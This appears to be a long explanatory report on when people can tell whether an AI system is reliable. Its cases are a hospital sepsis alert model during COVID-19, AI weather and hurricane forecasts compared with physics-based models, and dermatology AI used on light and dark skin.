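The nurses knew how often the alerts interrupted them, and they could see that their patients had changed. They also had their own assessments of the patients who triggered alerts. The published accounts do not mention any check of the alerts against outcomes before the pause, which would have been hard to do in those weeks. The committee did have evidence about workload and a strong reason to suspect the model.

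Someone who already has reason to expect a change in an AI's accuracy needs to check far fewer cases before abandoning it. A new disease that fills a hospital with feverish patients justifies strong suspicion from the start. Alerts also rose quickly. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was still at its usual level in the week of the first case and had more than doubled three weeks later.

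The hospital also risked little by pausing the alerts. If only one alerted stay in 38 involved a patient whose sepsis had not been treated promptly, the pause would delay few treatments, while answering the alerts took time from nurses who had none to spare. This argument supports the pause even if the model was as accurate as before. But the figure of one in 38 comes from before the pandemic. Exhausted staff caring for patients with an unfamiliar disease may have missed more cases of sepsis themselves, which would have made even a mediocre alert more useful than usual. The value of the alerts depends on how reliable they are compared with unaided nurses, and the pandemic may have made both less reliable.

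The pause seems reasonable, but it is weak evidence that users can tell when an AI has become inaccurate, because the nurses were responding to a rise in the number of alerts. If the pandemic had made the model miss more cases without raising more alerts, the nurses would have had no increase to complain about, and the alerts would probably have stayed on.

The pause also stopped alerts for patients without COVID-19, for whom the model may have worked as well as before. A hospital could instead raise the alert threshold temporarily, or hide alerts only for patients who test positive for COVID-19. It can also keep calculating scores in the background to check when the model has become useful again. Michigan and three other health systems kept calculating the original model's scores in the background after they switched to the second version.

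Michigan went back to using the model, although Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the university had decommissioned it. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four of their health systems used the original version's alerts until the second version replaced them, which happened at Michigan in November 2024. By then, outside tests had shown that the original was inaccurate even in normal conditions.

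Staff may stop responding to alerts if a hospital leaves unhelpful ones running. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a figure from one large health system, where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Staff may not have ignored all the other alerts, since a nurse can check the patient without clicking the button. But if staff do ignore most alerts without looking, they disregard correct ones at the same rate as false ones. If the hospital officially pauses the alerts instead, staff at least know that the warnings have stopped.

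### Slow change

Most models lose accuracy more gradually than this, and staff are much less likely to notice. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008–2010 and applied them, unchanged, to patients from 2017–2019. Of the four outcomes they predicted, AUROC fell most for sepsis, by 0.090.

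They translated this into what a clinician would see among 100 newly admitted patients, of whom 11 would develop sepsis:

| Per 100 patients | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases of sepsis | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms | 25 | 32 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 22% | 16% |

The model went from being correct for 71 of every 100 patients to 63, with one more missed case and seven more false alarms. That change would be almost impossible to notice from memory, especially if it built up over most of a decade. Even if it had happened overnight, someone who initially thought it 5% likely and checked every prediction against the outcome would need about 400 patients to become 95% sure of it. The data dated patients only to within three years, so they don't show how quickly accuracy fell.

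Retraining on data from 2008–2016 reduced the missed cases to three, though false alarms remained at 29. The researchers also tried several algorithms meant to make models resistant to change by finding patterns that hold in every period, but these did no better than ordinary training on the same years. A hospital therefore cannot rely on such methods as a substitute for checking and updating its models.

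Some models are more stable over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, and tested them on later years that included the pandemic. The team, which included staff of the software company Dedalus HealthCare, was testing its own models. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. At the heart and diabetes centre, it stayed between 12% and 13% from 2019 to 2021.

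The AUROC of both sepsis models stayed above 0.95 throughout, normally a sign that nothing has gone wrong, but alerts at the community hospital increased between 2018 and 2021. Sepsis was about as common there in both years, so the additional alerts were mostly false. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts would have been right in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably increased because patients' records had come to contain more observations. They found no significant loss in the model's overall usefulness for decisions, so the extra alerts may not have mattered much.

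They also saw no surge in alerts during COVID-19, and the rise at the community hospital had begun before the pandemic. In contrast to the American figures, this suggests that a pandemic need not overwhelm every sepsis model. But they reported alert rates by year, and an annual average could hide a surge that lasted a few weeks, like the one that led Michigan to act.

### Advice on recognising a shift

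Finlayson and colleagues wrote their letter because clinicians usually have to notice and report that a system has stopped working. They suggest that clinicians watch for disagreement between the model's predictions and their own judgement, and often ask whether their patients or way of working have recently changed or become unusual. A checklist groups the causes of dataset shift under three headings. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives the evidence behind the examples.

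- **Technology.** The hospital may have new scanners, laboratory tests or record-keeping software. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently.
- **Population and setting.** The model may be meeting a new group of patients, a new disease or a different kind of clinic. A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one.
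- **Behaviour.** Staff or patients may be acting differently, sometimes because of the AI itself. After new billing rules for sepsis came in, recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled almost overnight.

Only frontline staff would think to report some of these changes. Dermatologists, for instance, often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before surgery, and no one monitoring the hospital's computers would see a pen mark as a change in the data. In one test of a commercial melanoma detection system, those marks changed the rate at which it correctly cleared harmless moles by up to 40%.

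The advice to watch for disagreement needs care, because a model whose output always matches the clinician's judgment is of no use. Disagreement was also normal for the original sepsis model, since seven in eight of its alerts were false before the pandemic. A change in how often the model and clinician disagree should raise suspicion, as should a new pattern in their disagreements, such as alerts that cluster among patients with one disease. Even then, the clinician may be the one who is wrong if the illness is new.

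The checklist is expert opinion, and the paper reports no trial of whether clinicians who use it detect problems sooner. Its most likely benefit is that people will know when to start checking a model's predictions, for example when the laboratory adopts a new test.

Clinicians cannot manage changes in a model's accuracy alone, so Finlayson and colleagues want each hospital to have a committee that makes problems easy to report and tells people what happened after they reported one. The committee should also test models at a new site before clinicians there see the output, and track accuracy afterwards. Tracking matters most when accuracy declines gradually, because staff have no event to react to, such as the arrival of a new scanner or virus. The Boston model began to miss more cases of sepsis without any such event.

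## AI weather forecasts on ordinary days, record-breaking days and in hurricanes

Weather forecasters can learn when a model is accurate more easily than nurses can, because they find out within days whether each forecast was right and usually have several models to compare. Since about 2022 these have included AI models, which now often beat the older kind on average. Whether they also do so in the most dangerous weather has been disputed during 2026.

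A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of motion and heat to forecast the weather. An AI model starts from a similar estimate but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather. Most AI models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 is produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which also runs the leading physics-based global model. AI models need much less computing power to run. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports an official US estimate that the AI version of one global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version.

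AI weather forecasts may be less reliable when the weather does something that is not in their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that the equations of atmospheric motion still apply when a historical record is broken, whereas relationships learned from a few decades of data may not. Heat records are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, so the problem comes up regularly.

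### Errors on record-breaking days

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the European Centre's physics-based high-resolution forecast. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the models' training data. Any higher temperature in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a heat record, so an unusually mild January day could be one. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though a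 single heatwave can produce many heat records because it covers many cells.

The ranking reversed between ordinary days and record days. The last column below gives the approximate range of the error scales in the charts in Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 slides. Each range covers all the models and forecasts up to ten days ahead, so it shows how much harder record days are to forecast, but not how much the models' errors differed.

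| 2020 | More accurate at most lead times | Range of error scale |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all days | AI models, except Pangu-Weather | 1–4 °C |
| Heat records | HRES | 1–8 °C |
| Cold records | HRES | 2–10 °C |
| Wind speed, all days | AI models | 0.6–1.8 m/s |
| Wind records | HRES | 1–7 m/s |

HRES's advantage on record days was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern. Because records make up a tiny share of all readings, a model can do badly on them and still have the best overall average.

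### Why the forecasts fell short

The AI models' forecasts were usually too cool during heat records and too warm during cold ones. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap, as if something held the forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. A forecaster who saw a prediction just below the record could not tell whether to expect an ordinary hot day or a far hotter one that the model cannot represent.

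Another explanation doesn't involve any failure to extrapolate. All the AI models in the test were deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast rather than a range. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and temperatures of 37, 38, 39 and 44 °C are equally likely. A perfect model of this kind would predict the average, 39.5 °C, despite a one-in-four chance of breaking the record. If the temperature then reaches 44 °C, the forecast will be 4.5 °C too low. The apparent error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the model has made no mistake.

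HRES is different because it follows one physically possible course of the weather, in which the temperature may reach 44 °C. Testing only on days when records fell favours such forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that on record days in 2022, HRES was above the average of the European Centre's own set of physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time. They argue that comparing HRES with a forecast of the average confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

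To address part of this problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases in which the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the record. They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see how many false alarms it raised for a given number of correct warnings. HRES still did better, which averaging alone does not easily explain. But Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined deterministic forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of models. They also cite work showing that, after each model receives the same statistical correction, deterministic AI forecasts often contain more information about extremes than HRES forecasts do.

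It is therefore uncertain how much of the shortfall comes from a real inability to extrapolate. The cause matters less to someone who acts on the single number, because that number is too low on the most dangerous days either way.

### Newer models that forecast a range

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that probabilistic AI models do not have similar trouble. These models produce many possible forecasts, so they can give the chance of a record. Zhang and colleagues did not test them, but expected them to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data.

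Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) at forecasting heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On record days, the average of each AI ensemble was typically off by 1.4–2.9 °C, compared with 2.8–4.1 °C for the physics-based one. These two measures cover only days when records were broken, but the AI models also did better on scores that penalise false alarms. Checks against weather stations gave the same result.

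Most weather services statistically adjust raw forecasts before issuing them, which easily corrects part of the physics-based ensemble's weakness. One standard adjustment reduced the share of records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble to 9–16%. The adjusted forecasts still scored worse than the AI models' forecasts on measures that count false alarms, because they predicted records too often.

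Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also on 2022, and moved the threshold further and further beyond the old records. The AI models kept their lead for heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the lead times longer. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on the physics-based ensemble's errors. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too seldom, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often. The studies used different grids and reference data, and each covered only one year.

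Even some single-forecast models have predicted events unlike any in their training data. In January 2025, a snowstorm broke records along the US Gulf Coast, where the training data included no similar storm. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the European Centre's AI model predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. The developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common such successes are.

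The evidence now supports caution about older models that give a single forecast, and about extreme wind, but not about AI weather models as a whole. By October, a forecaster who had concluded from the April study that AI could not be trusted in record heat would have needed to narrow that conclusion. Functional specificity in trust therefore requires knowing which type of model produced a forecast.

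### How the Hurricane Center began using AI

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each tropical storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum sustained wind) for up to five days ahead. After each season, the Center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, worked with the National Hurricane Center on an AI hurricane model. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff and partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the Center began using AI models in late June 2025. At that stage, forecasters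 used the models as guidance, looking at them alongside other models before making their own forecast.

For Hurricane Erin in August, DeepMind's model had the lowest track and intensity errors for the first three days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). The hardest case was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October at Category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale, and caused 93 deaths across the Caribbean.

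Melissa was difficult to forecast because its steering winds were weak and model forecasts differed. The main US physics-based model, the GFS, kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* puts the model's average five-day track error at more than 500 miles. DeepMind's forecasts were much closer. They gave the Center's staff unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly about three days before landfall, as Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

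Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* shows that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had lower errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead, so the forecasters did not simply copy the AI. DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a weak tropical storm with winds of 40 knots (46 mph), the Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. It gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The AI helped forecasters make an extreme prediction, but nobody can know what they would have issued without it.

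### The results for 2025

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's own figures. The table shows average errors for forecasts one, three and five days ahead. HCCA blends models and corrects for their past errors. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast made from the storm's current behaviour and past storms. A forecast has skill only if it is more accurate than the baseline.

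| | Track error, nautical miles (1 / 3 / 5 days) | Intensity error, knots (1 / 3 / 5 days) |
|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | |
| Official forecast | 31 / 81 / 169 | 9.3 / 14.6 / 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 26 / 67 / 173 | 9.4 / 14.6 / 21.9 |
| HCCA | 31 / 87 / 162 | 9.2 / 17.7 / 21.3 |
| European physics-based model | 38 / 103 / 175 | 14.8 / 29.6 / 35.3 |
| Baseline | 89 / 294 / 429 | 13.7 / 31.0 / 37.3 |
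| **Eastern Pacific** | | |
| Official forecast | 27 / 53 / 112 | 7.9 / 10.5 / 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 28 / 45 / 87 | 8.6 / 12.9 / 16.7 |
| HCCA | 26 / 57 / 121 | 7.2 / 11.3 / 14.1 |
| European physics-based model | 35 / 71 / 136 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 26.0 |
| Baseline | 72 / 231 / 404 | 11.7 / 19.3 / 24.3 |

DeepMind's advantage over the official forecast varied with the ocean, the lead time and whether track or intensity was being forecast. In the Atlantic, its three-day track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's, but its five-day error was slightly higher. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track forecasts were clearly better, but its intensity forecasts were worse at every lead time. The official forecasters had usually seen DeepMind's output before they issued their own forecasts, so these results do not compare AI with people working without it.

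Google DeepMind (2026) says that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center's figures for Atlantic track error support this if the earlier model is the European physics-based one, whose error was 65 nautical miles at two days, compared with 67 for DeepMind at three days. The official two-day forecast was already more accurate, with an error of 49 nautical miles, so the Center itself gained less than a day.

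### Why two analyses of the same season differ

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, did a separate analysis of 2025. His preliminary figures in late October ranked DeepMind first for both track and intensity in both oceans, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Cangialosi and colleagues, however, write that official forecasts generally outperformed most models, and that DeepMind was slightly better in the Atlantic at short range. Hogsett calls the official forecast the most skilful, surpassing any individual model.

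The analyses differ partly because they compare different things. Franklin mainly ranked the models against each other, while the Center evaluated its own forecasts. Franklin's charts also combine the Atlantic and Pacific, which the Center reports separately. Averaging the Center's figures for the two oceans, weighted by the number of forecasts, puts DeepMind's track forecasts ahead of the official ones at every lead time and obscures its poor five-day result in the Atlantic.

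The same difference in accuracy can also look larger or smaller depending on the measure. The Center describes skill as the percentage improvement over the baseline. At three days in the Atlantic, the official track forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%. That difference of five percentage points in skill is equivalent to the 18% difference in error.

The analyses do differ on intensity. In the Center's final figures for the eastern Pacific, the best blends beat DeepMind at nearly every lead time. DeepMind was the best individual model up to two days ahead, but specialised hurricane models beat it at longer range. The disagreement is smaller when the oceans are combined, but it remains. Two days ahead, DeepMind's combined intensity error is 11.9 knots, which is lower than all other guidance, including the best blend at 12.4, but slightly higher than the official forecast at 11.8.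 At five days, several others have smaller errors than DeepMind. Franklin's autumn figures were also preliminary, while the Center used storm data finalised in February 2026.

Hogsett's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 track results. It may be true over several seasons, but the Center's three-year comparison does not include DeepMind's model, which had only one season of results. Neither analysis is fully independent of the developer, because Cangialosi, Martinez, Hogsett and Franklin all co-wrote *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the model. Still, the Center published many comparisons in which DeepMind's model did worse.

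### Good at tracks, poor at intensity

The European Centre's AI model, the AIFS, is a clear example of a model that deserves trust for one task and not another. In 2025 its average track error was lower than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to a chart by Franklin and Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published. Its intensity forecasts were no better than the baseline. Someone who trusted its wind speeds because its storm tracks were accurate would have expected much weaker hurricanes than actually occurred.

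AI models predict a hurricane's path better than its strength, mostly because of their training data. The path depends largely on wind patterns hundreds of miles across, which ERA5 represents well. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and ERA5's grid cells, roughly 28 km wide, blur them. A model trained on ERA5 therefore learns to underestimate hurricanes' strength. Training it to minimise error blurs the winds further, for the same reason that it smooths out record temperatures. DeepMind avoided much of this by adding records of past storms' actual positions and strengths to the training data.

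Physics-based models can have this weakness too. The European one had little or no skill at forecasting intensity in 2025, as the table shows, although it was one of the better models for Atlantic tracks at four and five days. Hurricane forecasters were therefore used to trusting a model's track forecast and ignoring its intensity forecast. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, found the same pattern in AI models on storms from 2023. They predicted tracks skilfully but needed a later correction or special training to produce realistic intensities.

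Differences in reliability between track and intensity forecasts are easier to learn because the two are separate outputs, which the Center scores in separate tables. Trusting them to different degrees is functional specificity in Lee and See's original sense. Learning that a model is less reliable on record-hot days is harder, because the forecast looks the same as on any other day. Accuracy also varies within intensity forecasting. DeepMind's ensemble was the best model in 2025 at predicting rapid strengthening two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range.

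An AI model's reputation for poor intensity forecasts can also become outdated. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that reduced its AI model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful. Forecasters therefore had reason during the 2026 season to reconsider the single forecast's intensity predictions but keep ignoring the ensemble's.

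### The 2026 season

In 2026, the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which automatically blend several models. The AI therefore influenced the official forecast even when a forecaster did not look at its output directly. DeepMind also increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts to as many as 1,000, which may help detect unlikely but dangerous outcomes.

In Franklin's figures up to 6 September, DeepMind again had the most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best.

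Hurricane Isaias followed the same pattern in October. Conventional models first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecasts pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. It came ashore in the Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane. But the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind did worse than the Center's blended forecast on intensity.

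DeepMind had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. People planning an evacuation need a forecast that does not reverse every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Its forecasters handle the trade-off between reacting late and reacting to noise on the public's behalf.

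### One storm is not enough

Hogsett warned against judging a model by one storm, and said that traditional models had done better in some other cases. A DeepMind representative gave Freedman the same warning about Melissa. The advice is sound, because one storm can change the results for a whole season. Melissa alone raised the GFS's average Atlantic track error for 2025 by roughly 20–30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

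One season is a small sample. The Center's five-day comparison for the Atlantic used only 59 forecasts, and many were made a few hours apart for the same storm, so if one was wrong, the next probably was too. The difference between DeepMind's error of 173 nautical miles and the official forecast's 169 could easily be due to chance. DeepMind's lead in predicting storm tracks is more convincing because it appeared in two oceans in 2025 and again in 2026.

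But by the time forecasters have waited for enough storms to judge one version of an AI model, they may be using the next. Google updated the software that locates storms in its forecasts in September 2025, partway through the season, so that year's results cover more than one version. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that AI models receive updates within months or even weeks, while traditional models receive them once a year at best.

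### Blending models

The Center's usual response to uneven skill is to combine models. This works because errors in different directions partly cancel out. If two unbiased models have typical errors a and b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

½ √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Suppose two forecasts of a hurricane's position are each typically off by 60 nautical miles. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 42 nautical miles if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about 57 if the correlation is 0.8.

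AI and physics-based models work differently and tend to make different errors, which Hogsett considers very valuable to forecasters. Adding a second AI model may help less. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to go wrong on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because the models had learned from the same data. The researchers recommend that weather services keep running both AI and physics-based models.

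A simple average also becomes less accurate if one member is very bad. In the example above, replacing one model with another that is typically off by 200 nautical miles would raise the average's error to 104 nautical miles, far worse than using the good model alone. HCCA therefore gives more weight to models that have done well and is designed to correct their biases. With separate weights for track and intensity, a blend can use a model like the AIFS for track and give it little weight for intensity. This spares the forecaster some of the work of deciding which model to trust for which task, known as functional specificity.

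Blending loses accuracy when one model is clearly the best. In 2025 the HCCA blend had a three-day Atlantic track error of 87 nautical miles, compared with 67 for DeepMind's model, but nobody could have known at the start of the season that DeepMind's would do better. Weights based on past results will also be out of date when a model has just improved or got worse. That is partly why forecasters still decide which models to favour for a particular storm.

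### What makes forecasters trust a model

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Experienced forecasters described learning which models do better in which weather by using them repeatedly in their own area, and some said they would not believe in a model until they had tried it themselves. This habit is close to what functional specificity requires, and the forecasters had developed it with ordinary models before the new AI ones arrived.

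Each forecaster then examined one of two experimental AI products, which predicted either large hail or how thunderstorms would be organised. They rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read about how it worked and how accurate it had been, and rated it again. Initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three people declined to give one because they knew too little. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. Accuracy statistics raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, more than any other information that all of them saw.

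Nobody gave a 10, and higher ratings did not mean people were ready to use the product. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said that using new guidance once or twice would not be enough. In the survey before the interviews, at least half of respondents considered it essential, both during training and in daily work, to know how a model fails.

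Knowing that a product used AI seems to have had little effect on forecasters' opinions of it. Cains and colleagues described the products as AI to some forecasters and as new guidance to others, and found no meaningful difference in their assessments. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters up to July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting*. They found that the AI label did not hurt perceptions and made some people more excited. Many of the forecasters' worries were about AI replacing them.

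These studies, which predate the use of DeepMind's hurricane model, recorded what forecasters said about unfamiliar prototypes, not whether they relied on them at the right times. Current hurricane specialists express some unease about not knowing why AI models get a forecast right. Franklin told Freedman that DeepMind's model was in some ways harder to use than the physics-based ones, because its forecasts aren't constrained by physics. The Center still adopted it within a season of first using it, which suggests that a strong record can outweigh a lack of explanation, at least when people can check every forecast.

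A forecasting model's accuracy record is more useful when it is broken down by type of weather. In user studies for a rainfall forecasting system, Kim, Choi and colleagues (*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, 2025) found that users needed to see how the model performed in different rainfall scenarios so that they could recognise its biases. Users also wanted to see the model's reasoning and its confidence in each forecast.

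*AICON* (2026) reports that forecasters at Germany's weather service compared the service's AI model with other models almost every day before it went into operation. They judged its rain forecasts to be as good as those of the service's physics-based model, but noticed that it, like the other models, predicted too little rain at the peak of a few extreme events.

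## Medical AI and patients who are rare in its training data

Doctors are slow to learn from experience which patients a medical AI works poorly for, because they see few patients of any rare kind and, unlike weather forecasters, may never find out whether the advice was right.

Much of the research concerns skin disease, because most collections of skin images come from people with light skin. Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 review that pooled 18 studies, found good overall performance (AUROC about 0.88), but accuracy tended to be lower for types IV to VI.

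### Sparse data and biased labels

Data on a group are sparse when they include too few of its patients for a model to learn what disease looks like in them. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI skin cancer detector for primary care. *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that the agency flagged how little evidence there was on the share of cancers the device catches in people with skin types IV to VI. The device might do worse for these patients or just as well. A doctor who knows only that the data are sparse has no reason to adjust the device's answer up or down. The sensible response is to be less certain of the answer and look for other evidence, such as a biopsy or a second opinion.

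Labels are the recorded diagnoses that a model learns from. They are biased when they are wrong more often for one group, usually in one direction. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote an example from the computer scientist Jenna Wiens. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that being female lowers the risk.

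Suppose that 20% of women with certain symptoms have heart failure, but doctors have recorded it in only 14%. A model trained on those records will estimate the risk at 14%, and adding more records of the same kind will not correct the estimate. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 15%, these women will go untreated. A doctor who knows that three in ten cases are missing from the records can divide the estimate by 0.7 to get 20%, provided the missed cases resemble the recorded ones.

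The doctor should take the model's reassurances about women less seriously, but its warnings at least as seriously as before. Trusting the model less in general for women would be wrong, because the doctor would then discount the warnings too.

The effect of sparse data is also easier to detect than the effect of biased labels. Testing the model on enough patients from the group will show the effect of sparse data, but it will miss the effect of biased labels if the test records have the same omissions as the training records. The model will then be scored as correct when it misses cases that doctors missed.

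Sparse data on a group of patients can cause errors in a predictable direction if the group differs from the majority in a known way. For example, the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A model trained mostly on light skin will therefore probably miss it more often on dark skin.

The direction of a label bias can also be less certain than it looks. *CAMEO* (2026) cites evidence that doctors underdiagnose eczema on dark skin or score it as milder because redness is harder to see there. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined skin images that people had labelled for visible signs. Among patients with the same disease, the odds of a "redness" label were only about a sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin. If this was because the labellers had overlooked redness, separate written captions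 should have mentioned it more often in the dark-skin images that lacked the label, but they did not. The check used only 109 images, too few to settle the question. A doctor who raised every severity score for dark skin might therefore be correcting an error that does not exist.

### Doctors diagnosing skin disease with an even-handed AI

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the AI is equally accurate for light and dark skin. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with some trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, with no other information about the patient. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but 78% showed one of eight main diseases, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma.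 About a third of the images showed dark skin (types V and VI).

For each image, the doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses and then saw the AI's suggestion. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis, and were then told the right answer. They knew the AI was imperfect but not how accurate it was. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the dark-skin images and 56% of the light-skin ones. Half of the doctors instead saw suggestions from an artificially improved version, which was right for 82% and 84% respectively.

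Without AI, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis for 38% of images and primary care physicians for 19%. Across all the doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin. The table shows how the ordinary AI changed doctors' accuracy on the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with AI | 36% | 22% |
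| Any listed diagnosis right, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis right, with AI | 60% | 47% |
| Gap between light and dark skin | No significant increase | About 5 points wider with AI |

Primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were, on average, nine percentage points more accurate when they used the AI. Patients with dark skin benefited too, but their gain was five points smaller than that of patients with light skin, even though the AI was no less accurate for them. The difference probably came from how the physicians used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues think the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases that they then had to rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

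The generalists seem to have been partly aware that they were less accurate on dark skin, because they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist. If doctors should follow whichever adviser is more likely to be right, they also had more reason to accept the AI's suggestions for these patients, since the AI was no less accurate on dark skin. Accepting every suggestion would have made their leading diagnosis right more than half the time on the main diseases, compared with the 22% they achieved. But they could not have known this at the start. The AI had only nine categories to choose from, while the doctors did not know which diseases would appear.

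Doctors adjusted their overall reliance to the AI's accuracy. On images for which both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list 47% of the time with the improved AI and 40% with the ordinary one, and primary care physicians did so 61% and 54% of the time. The difference must therefore reflect what the doctors had learned from other images. Learning how accurate the AI was for one group would have been much harder, because the main analysis used each doctor's first ten diagnoses, of which only about three would have been on dark skin.

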